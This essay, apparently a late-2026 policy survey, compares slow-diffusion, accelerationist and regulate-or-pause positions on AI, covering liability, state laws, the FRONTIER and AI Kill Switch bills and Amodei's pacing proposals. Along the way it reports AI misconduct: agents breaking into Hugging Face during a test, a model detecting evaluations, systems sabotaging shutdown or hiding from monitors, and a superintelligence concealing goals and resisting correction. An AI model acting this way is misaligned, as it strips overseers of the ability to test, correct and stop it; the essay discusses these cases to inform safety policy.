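AI might help a company reorganise itself, which electricity could not do for a factory. The writer Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, thinks much depends on whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't remove obstacles that lie outside the system. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect some of the gains in law to disappear because each side will use AI to outdo the other.

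Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that models now have the intelligence to surpass people in every field. According to Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, they still lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Narayanan and Kapoor could have listed much the same gaps, but they regard filling them as most of the work, while Wang treats them as the last few items to finish.

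The AI companies' own conduct offers evidence for both sides. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and Anthropic has started a joint venture, Ode, that places its engineers inside other businesses. These companies would have little need to send people if models could already manage their own adoption. But they have AI to help them, which the makers of electric generators did not, and this much money and effort could shorten the later stages.

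### Harm that needs no adoption

The journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI will change jobs slowly but thinks its dangers may justify extraordinary measures. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this, because an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more.

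Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on a comparison with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. For years, fuzzers and similar tools have found flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone could download the tools. Defenders could use them more effectively than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that language models are a real improvement, but they see no obvious reason why society can't absorb them, since it absorbed the earlier tools without extraordinary measures.

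The comparison with fuzzing is useful but incomplete. A speaker on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever guessed that automated tools already account for 80 or 90% of the flaws that developers find and fix in browsers, but rejected the idea that language models are just a repeat of fuzzing. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay, concludes that AI will eventually favour defenders in finding flaws but mostly favours attackers in exploiting them. Exploit development is the skill in which Mythos Preview was above the trend.

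Anthropic also expects defenders to benefit most in the end, after a transition that may be "tumultuous". In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) think phones and web browsers will do well because their makers can patch them easily. But cars, fridges and electrical transformers are online too, and Schneier and Raghavan expect perhaps a few years of constant hacks. Slow diffusion gives workers time to adjust to AI, but it hurts security because fixes also take time to spread and attackers can act before they arrive.

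Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a smooth transition either. Teenagers once brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and the two think schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk. They want governments to fund AI-assisted security testing there and rewards for experts who report flaws.

### Acting on the slow view

Researchers who accept this position would spend less time predicting AGI and more time measuring what people use AI for now and for how long. They would test products with working professionals instead of relying on exam scores. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their agent-testing project into an early warning system that would show when agents become capable enough to have large effects in a given field.

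They advise businesses to run careful experiments before adopting AI products. They offer investors little direct guidance, but if rivals can copy a technical advance within months, a record-breaking model should add less to a company's value than customers who have reorganised their work around its products.

On this view, governments have the most to do. An announcement of AGI would give them no particular reason to act that week, but by then they should have paid for defences and trained staff. That takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which Narayanan and Kapoor admit the US federal government is not known for. They suspect this difficulty is why restrictions on AI companies look so tempting, since a president can impose some of them alone. They warn that if governments neglect the slower work, they will have to fall back on extraordinary measures that cost more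 and protect people less.

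## The case for moving faster

Some people, often called accelerationists, respond to a capability jump by wanting the next one sooner. They usually give several reasons at once: that delay leads to preventable deaths, that inventors do best when they don't need permission, that China will take any lead America gives up, and that courts and customers already punish unsafe products. These reasons depend on different assumptions about AI, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

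### What waiting costs

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument about lives. Bostrom is a philosopher whose 2014 book persuaded many readers that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might kill everyone. The paper starts from the 170,000 people who die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He prefers this to the comparison some critics make with Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette walks away healthy.

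In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If AI permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone, people would live another (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, which exceeds 40 whenever x is below about 97%. That limit depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

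That model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model allows for waiting, which gives researchers time to reduce the risk while people go on dying. Under his assumptions, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the annual death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is a little over nine years if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and less than two years if it removes nine tenths. If it removes only a hundredth, the best choice is to launch at once, because the deaths during a delay would outweigh the reduction in risk.

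Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they could deploy, because they can then test that system directly. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that he favours hurrying to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years.

The numbers probably overstate the harm of waiting. Bostrom's model uses a 2.5% annual chance of death for everyone, but 170,000 deaths a day are only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that lower rate, the nine-year wait would become about twenty years. The right figure is somewhere in between, because people's risk of dying rises as they age.

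Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted future people too, and concluded that safety matters more than speed even though each year of delay is an enormous loss. In a reply under the online version of the new paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he wouldn't endorse the narrower view all things considered. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as a case for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom says his analysis implies no particular policy, but he lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. For example, a pause that came too early could discredit later ones, and hardware could keep improving during a pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends.

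In his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen does not attempt the calculation. He calls deaths "a form of murder" if faster AI development could have prevented them.

Delay also costs money. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman cite a projection of $10.3 trillion in AI investment between 2025 and 2032. They use it to argue against a September bill that would pause AI development indefinitely and create a federal department to control the technology. But investment is a cost until somebody benefits from it. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez points out that if companies stopped building stronger models, people could keep using today's, which they have barely begun to exploit. If she is right, a delay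 of a few months would cost much less than the investment figures suggest.

### Building without permission

Thierer's main subject is what he calls permissionless innovation, the idea that society thrives when inventors don't need approval in advance. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls a "mother, may I" approach. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would let experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted laws against specific abuses.

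Thierer (2025) relied mostly on history when he told a House subcommittee that America tries new technologies before regulating them, while Europe regulates first. In the 1990s, Congress and the Clinton administration let the internet be "born free", and American companies now lead almost every part of computing. He blames regulation for the weakness of Europe's digital industry. He also argues that complicated rules favour large companies over small ones because large companies can afford the paperwork. Andreessen (2023) similarly wanted the large AI companies to build as fast as they could, but without rules that would protect them from competition by start-ups and open-source developers.

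The comparison with Europe is suggestive, but Europe also has less venture capital and a more fragmented market, so regulation can't be the only cause. Thierer is less hands-off than his slogan suggests. He wants two federal bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to oversee the safety of frontier models, and he suggests that Congress could give them more money and authority. He most strongly opposes each state writing its own rules. When he testified, more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country.

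### A rival state

If China would reach the same capability a few months after the United States, an American delay would leave the danger in place and only make China more likely to get there first. The Trump administration relied on this argument in September 2026, after the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He also said, "Whoever wins AI, wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

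The administration was less hands-off than this sounds. It had barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models in June. James Pethokoukis, in *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, cites Thierer's complaint about an informal national-security review that could hold up a model's release with little public explanation.

The rivalry is a reason to stay ahead, but staying ahead doesn't require going as fast as possible. A country with an eight-month lead could spend four months of it on safety and still be in front. Bostrom calls this "burning a lead" and finds it relatively attractive because it needs no new bureaucracy and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But it requires a lead, and the size of America's lead over China, including China's open-weight models, is disputed.

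Winning may also depend less on having the strongest model than on how widely people use AI. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, defines victory as AI spreading rapidly and making companies throughout the economy more productive.

### "Go ahead"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in September for pacing, which means slowing gains in frontier capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. He wanted outside evaluators at every leading company and an exemption from antitrust law so that the companies could agree on limits. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him.

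David Sacks answered them on September 13. He had been the White House's AI adviser until March and now chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). In August he had attacked testing models before release as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. "China's gonna win if we do this", he said, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

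In his September post, which Townhall (2026) quoted nearly in full, Sacks told the two companies that he would support a decision to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. "You guys are the frontier," he wrote, arguing that they had a duopoly by market share, revenue growth and capability, and that they themselves claimed their lead was widening. But he said they should stop pretending that they needed permission, a government suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or an approval process that would override product liability. Sacks also denied that the evaluator METR was independent, citing its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, and saw no need for such evaluators to police competitors who were behind the frontier.

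He doubted that the companies' motives were purely altruistic. They faced huge product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and customers already avoided unpredictable models. After the Hugging Face break-in, it was good business to give up some raw power for reliability. A slowdown would also allow a more intelligent debate about regulation than Senator Bernie Sanders's demand to shut everything down, though China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. The companies would earn goodwill if they slowed down without conditions, but insisting on their preferred rules first would look like blackmail. If they didn't slow down at all, the public would know that they had been seeking regulatory capture or running an "election-season psyop".

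Some of this holds up well. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) also concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic set the pace. Meta's Alexandr Wang said on the same day that people need agents they can trust to do what they ask, as The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reported, which fits Sacks's view that alignment is what customers want. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as intended.)

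Sacks is less convincing when he suggests that the two companies could avoid superintelligence simply by agreeing not to build it. Either company can slow down alone without an antitrust waiver, but an agreement between them to limit what they build might need one, because antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from making such agreements. And a company that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and researchers to the other, as Rodriguez argues.

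Customers also can't punish faults they don't notice. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that outside testers told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. A business that buys Astra to write software will find out if the software fails, but it has no way to determine whether the model is safe when those testers couldn't.

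### Harm larger than a company

Sacks's opponents take the liability part of his case most seriously. Josh Marshall, who plainly dislikes Sacks, agrees in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* (2026) that liability is a key issue. He thinks the large technology companies have spent 25 years leaving other people to bear the costs of their products.

The European Union will soon rely more heavily on liability. From 9 December 2026, as Constantin notes, it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless. But the new rules compensate only individuals, so they wouldn't help a company in Hugging Face's position. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also weren't a product that OpenAI had put on the market.

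A more general problem is that a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $16 trillion in damage, roughly what the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that covid-19 would cost the United States. The expected damage is $160 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $10 billion, because they can lose only the value of the company. A $50 billion precaution that removed the risk would therefore be worthwhile for society but not for them. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. In the worst case, human extinction, the company would pay nothing because nobody would be left to sue it.

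Governments can require companies to carry insurance, but insurers limit how much risk they will cover. In the 1950s they wouldn't cover the full risk of a reactor accident, so in 1957 Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability and promised public money above what private insurers would pay.

Liability probably works well for harms a leading AI company could afford to pay for, which include most hacks and faulty products, but it works badly for the disasters the companies say worry them most. Relying on it also fits poorly with the history Thierer admires. One of the laws he praises, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, included Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The White House has also been wary of lawsuits. In its March 2026 recommendations to Congress, it warned against "open-ended liability" in rules to protect children from AI, according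 to *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* (Tree of Woe, 2026).

### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Accelerationists often point to nuclear power as a technology that fearful regulators ruined. *Radical Optionality*, by the legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026), largely agrees. It argues that excessive rules kept nuclear plants from competing on cost, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result.

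Hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. Winter and Bullock expect transformative AI to have major military uses, perhaps as important as those of nuclear fission, and doubt that any government would leave such a technology unregulated. They conclude that people who favour a hands-off policy usually assume, often without saying so, that AI will stay fairly modest.

Pethokoukis openly assumes that super-advanced AI isn't on the horizon. If it isn't, he would treat AI companies in a more "normal" fashion, and he cites a survey in which five out of six AI technologists expected that it wasn't. TheZvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, finds the same assumption among opponents of a slower pace, whose idea of fast progress is "not all that fast". The objection doesn't apply to Bostrom, who expects superintelligence and still wants to hurry, though he would pause before deploying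 it. It is more awkward for the administration, because if whoever wins AI wins everything, a government can hardly leave AI to the market.

The analogy is imperfect because a reactor and a bomb are separate objects, so a government can license one and forbid the other. Dean Ball concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was both a weapon and the next big thing in business software. He thinks laissez-faire is unlikely to work for such models. But he opposes a licensing agency because it would concentrate too much power over too broad a technology, and he wants private organisations to do much of the checking of companies' safety claims.

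### Defence first, or slower to be faster

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and software that is hard to hack. He calls this defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Winter and Bullock describe it as a way to avoid a future in which a closed, centralised project develops transformative AI under government secrecy. In January 2025 Buterin added an emergency option, a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if these technologies and liability rules weren't enough.

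Defensive acceleration avoids the choice between speeding everything up and slowing everything down. It is easy to apply to air filters, which are of little use to an attacker, but much harder to apply to general-purpose AI, because a model that can help developers find flaws in their software can also help attackers find them. Anthropic tried to get around this by giving defenders Mythos Preview first, which works only until others have a similar model.

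Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues that people who want fast progress should welcome a slower frontier. His motto, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying about haste. The events of the summer fit his argument well. OpenAI had left its monitoring off before the Hugging Face break-in and lost weeks of training afterwards. The break-in also turned politicians against the industry. Anyone who fears the bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which includes an indefinite pause and prison sentences of up to 20 years, has good reason to want to prevent similar accidents.

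### What accelerationists want done

Under this position, researchers would mostly continue their work and treat safety as part of making a product that works. Bostrom would have them prepare for the period just after a very capable system exists, when he expects them to learn the most from testing. Buterin would move some of them to defensive work. Investors would fund the next generation of models and the companies that use them. If Sacks is right about liability, investors should also ask how much a company could owe after a serious cyberattack, and value careless companies less.

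Accelerationists want governments to enforce existing law, override conflicting state rules and let companies proceed without waiting for approval. They would treat a jump as a reason to help businesses adopt the new capability quickly. They agree less about what officials need to know. Sacks admits that he doesn't see what the companies see in their laboratories, and he would leave the decision to slow down to them. Bostrom's short pause has to come at the right moment, and a government that wanted to encourage it would need some access to unreleased models to recognise that moment.

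## The case for regulating first or slowing development

Trial and error works when people survive the errors and have time to correct them. People who want binding rules on powerful AI models before the next capability jump, and people who want the jumps to come more slowly, doubt that AI will meet these conditions. Many people, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, now want both rules and a slower pace, but either is possible without the other. A government could require every new model to pass a safety test without limiting how many are released each year, and a company could delay its next model without any law requiring it.

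### Weak and strong precaution

Both positions draw on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a serious danger before they have proof of it. Its weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations summit in 1992. Under that declaration, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

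The strong form also shifts the burden of proof. In 1998, scientists, lawyers and campaigners meeting at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin declared that this burden belongs to whoever wants to carry out a risky activity. For AI, the weak form lets a legislature require safety tests before anyone has shown that a model can help kill thousands of people. The strong form would bar a company from releasing a model until it had shown that the model wouldn't help anyone do this.

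The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids everything, because regulation carries risks too. A government that delays AI might delay a cure for cancer, and it can't prove that it won't. To avoid this problem, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that strict precaution should apply only when nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, some outcomes are unacceptable, and people lose little that they care about by being careful.

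AI meets the first two conditions if human extinction is a realistic possibility. Whether it meets the third depends on how long the delay lasts. A delay of a few months would sacrifice little if Luisa Rodriguez is right that people have barely begun to exploit today's models. But more than a billion people will die in the next twenty years, and a superintelligence could save many of them if Nick Bostrom is right. Gardiner's version therefore supports a short delay much better than an indefinite one.

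### Published plans and outside audits

Adam Thierer's complaint about "mother, may I" rules applies to the strong form, but the American state laws on frontier models are much weaker. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can fine them up to $1 million per violation. But no official judges whether the plan is good enough, and none can use the law to stop a release.

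New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which adds outside audits of companies' practices.

Amodei supported all three laws. He explained in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. Disclosure would produce the evidence for a better law later.

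Disclosure has proved a fairly weak tool. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 but also kept its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this shows a company can file one document for the law and use another for its real decisions. California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face wouldn't qualify on that ground.

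### Testing before release

By June 2026, Amodei had concluded from Claude Mythos Preview that the evidence had arrived. He proposed rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they may carry passengers. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency or an authorised private organisation would run the tests. The government could then block or reverse the release of any model that posed unacceptable risks.

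Amodei's proposal comes closest to the strong form of the principle, because a model would have to pass testing before its public release. The comparison with aviation is weaker than it looks, because engineers understand why wings fail better than why AI models do, and because OpenAI's Astra model could often detect that it was being tested, which an aircraft can't do.

In July, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for an international standards body to set protocols for new models. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Such a body can draw on the industry's expertise and revise its protocols faster than a legislature can revise a law. But a standards body's protocols normally bind a company only if the company agrees or a government makes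 them compulsory.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would have licensed private inspectors do much of the judging. Like California's law, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and gives larger companies more duties. The top tier covers companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending within three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. These companies would have to hire an independent verification organisation and show it unredacted records on request.

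A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The model must also have contributed by helping someone develop a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or by escaping control. The secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding.

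Verifiers would also assess a company's ordinary precautions. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), those precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This cost-benefit analysis requires estimates that nobody can make well. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion but might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. The precautions would be adequate if the chance of disaster were below 0.5%. The verifier would have to determine whether that chance was one in a hundred or one in a thousand, which no existing test can do.

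### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act lets companies release the systems they want and prepares for cases where something goes wrong. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reported that the act covers a system only if it would cost more than $100 million to develop at American cloud-computing prices, is offered to outside users, and earns its operator at least $500 million a year.

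The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, would decide whether an incident justified an emergency order. Such an incident might involve a system that sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitors, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct nobody intended. The secretary could order the company to restrict access to the system, reduce its computing power, disable one capability, return to an earlier version or shut it down. The company would have to comply or pay up to $20 million a day.

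Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced this bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, but it might not have applied to that incident. It excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A shutdown order would also not stop copies of a model running on somebody else's computers.

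The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, and it would have required OpenAI to report a loss of control even though nobody was hurt. But an emergency order requires an impending catastrophe, and the break-in did little damage. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close known gaps earlier. OpenAI's experience supports this. When the first warning sign appeared in late May, a modest order to switch on its monitoring might have been enough.

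Neither bill had passed by late November. Lieu wanted a vote before he joins the House Democratic leadership in January. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own rules on the same subjects, and Trahan was rewriting it to let stricter state laws survive. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

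### From the pause letter to the employees' letter

None of these rules limits how fast models improve, as long as each model passes. The best-known early demand for a slower pace came in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading company paused, and Musk announced a new AI company that July.

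In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

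The letter's signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which explains how so many people could sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found wide disagreement in their personal comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a planned approach was better than panic in a crisis. The letter is therefore good evidence that people who build AI expect it to speed up, but it does little to show that they agree on a remedy.

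Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). His resignation helped bring the safety debate to the general public that week, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). It added little new evidence about the models, but a warning from someone who has just given up a job at the company is harder to dismiss as marketing than one from its chief executive.

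### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, goes further than the employees' letter. It calls for companies to slow down now, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. The speedup came mainly from AI helping to build its own successors. A few months earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had described how the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, though no system was yet designing its successor alone.

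Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face break-in. It did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He estimated the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

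1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Banks already work with resident supervisors in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
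3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Amodei hoped to gain a year or two before models reach critical capabilities. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for running AI companies more carefully, aligning models, testing them for longer, and studying what happens inside them (interpretability).

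### What a speed limit would do

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a stated capability level are developed in a given country or worldwide. Daniel Eth, quoted by TheZvi, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car unless someone can turn it off.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) proposes five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of AI self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators would be able to block training and internal use as well as releases. This closes a gap in his June proposal, which would have let OpenAI run its hacking tests without interference.

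The speed limit is the most original part. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.

A short wait before each new generation of models could prevent most of a runaway acceleration while adding only a tolerable delay when progress is slow. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first generation takes six months to build and each generation helps build the next in two thirds of the time. The second takes four months, the third less than three, and the tenth under five days, so all ten arrive within 18 months. With a three-month wait added to each generation, the first takes nine months instead of six, the tenth takes just over three months instead of five days, and all ten take almost four years.

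The wait works only if somebody can define "much more capable". Otherwise, a company could divide one large improvement into several small ones and never trigger it. Amodei's final principle has the same weakness. It would forbid companies to train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, but he proposed no thresholds and left an agency to set them.

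Anthropic has begun to follow a milder version of these rules. It delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and since mid-October it has given six METR researchers access similar to its own staff's. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* also reported a waiting period of 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. He describes these measures as experiments, so the company could drop them.

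### The case for stopping

Amodei still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar disagree, and their proposed bill would permanently ban companies from developing superintelligence. Casar replied to Amodei's November essay, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Under a slowdown, companies would still be working toward superintelligence, which voters have never agreed to.

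The most developed argument for a halt comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers train a modern AI until it performs well, without directly designing its goals, and that nobody can inspect the network to determine what goals it has learned. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to hide them and the ability to resist correction. Researchers can practise only on weaker systems, but their methods must work on the first system strong enough to defeat them. They conclude that a few more months of testing can't make superintelligence safe, and they want an international treaty that prevents anyone from assembling enough computing power to build one.

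They and Amodei disagree mainly about whether lessons from today's models will carry over to far stronger ones. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". But thezvi says the November essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes Anthropic can build superintelligence safely, or how the company would find out in time if it couldn't. That criticism seems fair, because Anthropic's promise to stop if it ever loses confidence is only as useful as its ability to notice the problem.

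Advocates of a ban also face the problem of writing a definition that courts can apply. A summary of the Sanders-Casar bill describes superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Today's best models already exceed almost everyone in mathematics, yet they may still fail at tasks that people find easy. The summary also covers systems capable of dominating humans, but nobody can safely test for that ability.

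A ban with conditions for lifting it is easier to defend than an indefinite one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio were among the first to sign. These conditions give researchers a goal, but scientists disagree so much about AI that they may not reach a consensus for decades.

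Amodei could clarify the debate by separating whether a halt is feasible from whether it is desirable. If a halt is infeasible because China wouldn't join, he might still welcome one that included China. Thezvi has asked him to say whether he would.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers couldn't have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. Models now do deceive and attack, so slowing down would give researchers time to study that behavior.

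Bostrom similarly argues for hurrying towards a capable system and pausing only then. It is plausible that alignment research is more useful once such a system exists, but Amodei overstates the contrast with research on weaker models. In October 2023, Anthropic's own researchers published a method for identifying concepts inside a tiny language model. The following May, they applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models, so their work on the small model had helped them study a large one.

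Developers could have used a pause for policy work as well as alignment research. The 2023 letter asked them to work with lawmakers on regulators, audits and liability rules during that time. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. If institutions take years to build, then 2023 was a good time to start, regardless of how much researchers could have learned from GPT-4. But a six-month pause would not have guaranteed that anyone would start building them, and laws from that year might have focused on the wrong risks.

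A company could also use this argument to postpone its slowdown indefinitely, because next year's models will always teach researchers more than this year's. To justify slowing down now, Amodei has to claim that current models are informative enough and the next ones dangerous enough. The Hugging Face break-in gives him decent evidence for this, and he had nothing like it in 2023. On balance he is right to support a slower pace now, but his reasons don't show that he was right to reject a slowdown then.

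### What regulators know

Amodei himself raises the objection that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He has watched Anthropic struggle with its own safety rules. He warns that if a company commits to a fixed list of requirements, those that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A legislature may need years to revise a list that a company could change next month.

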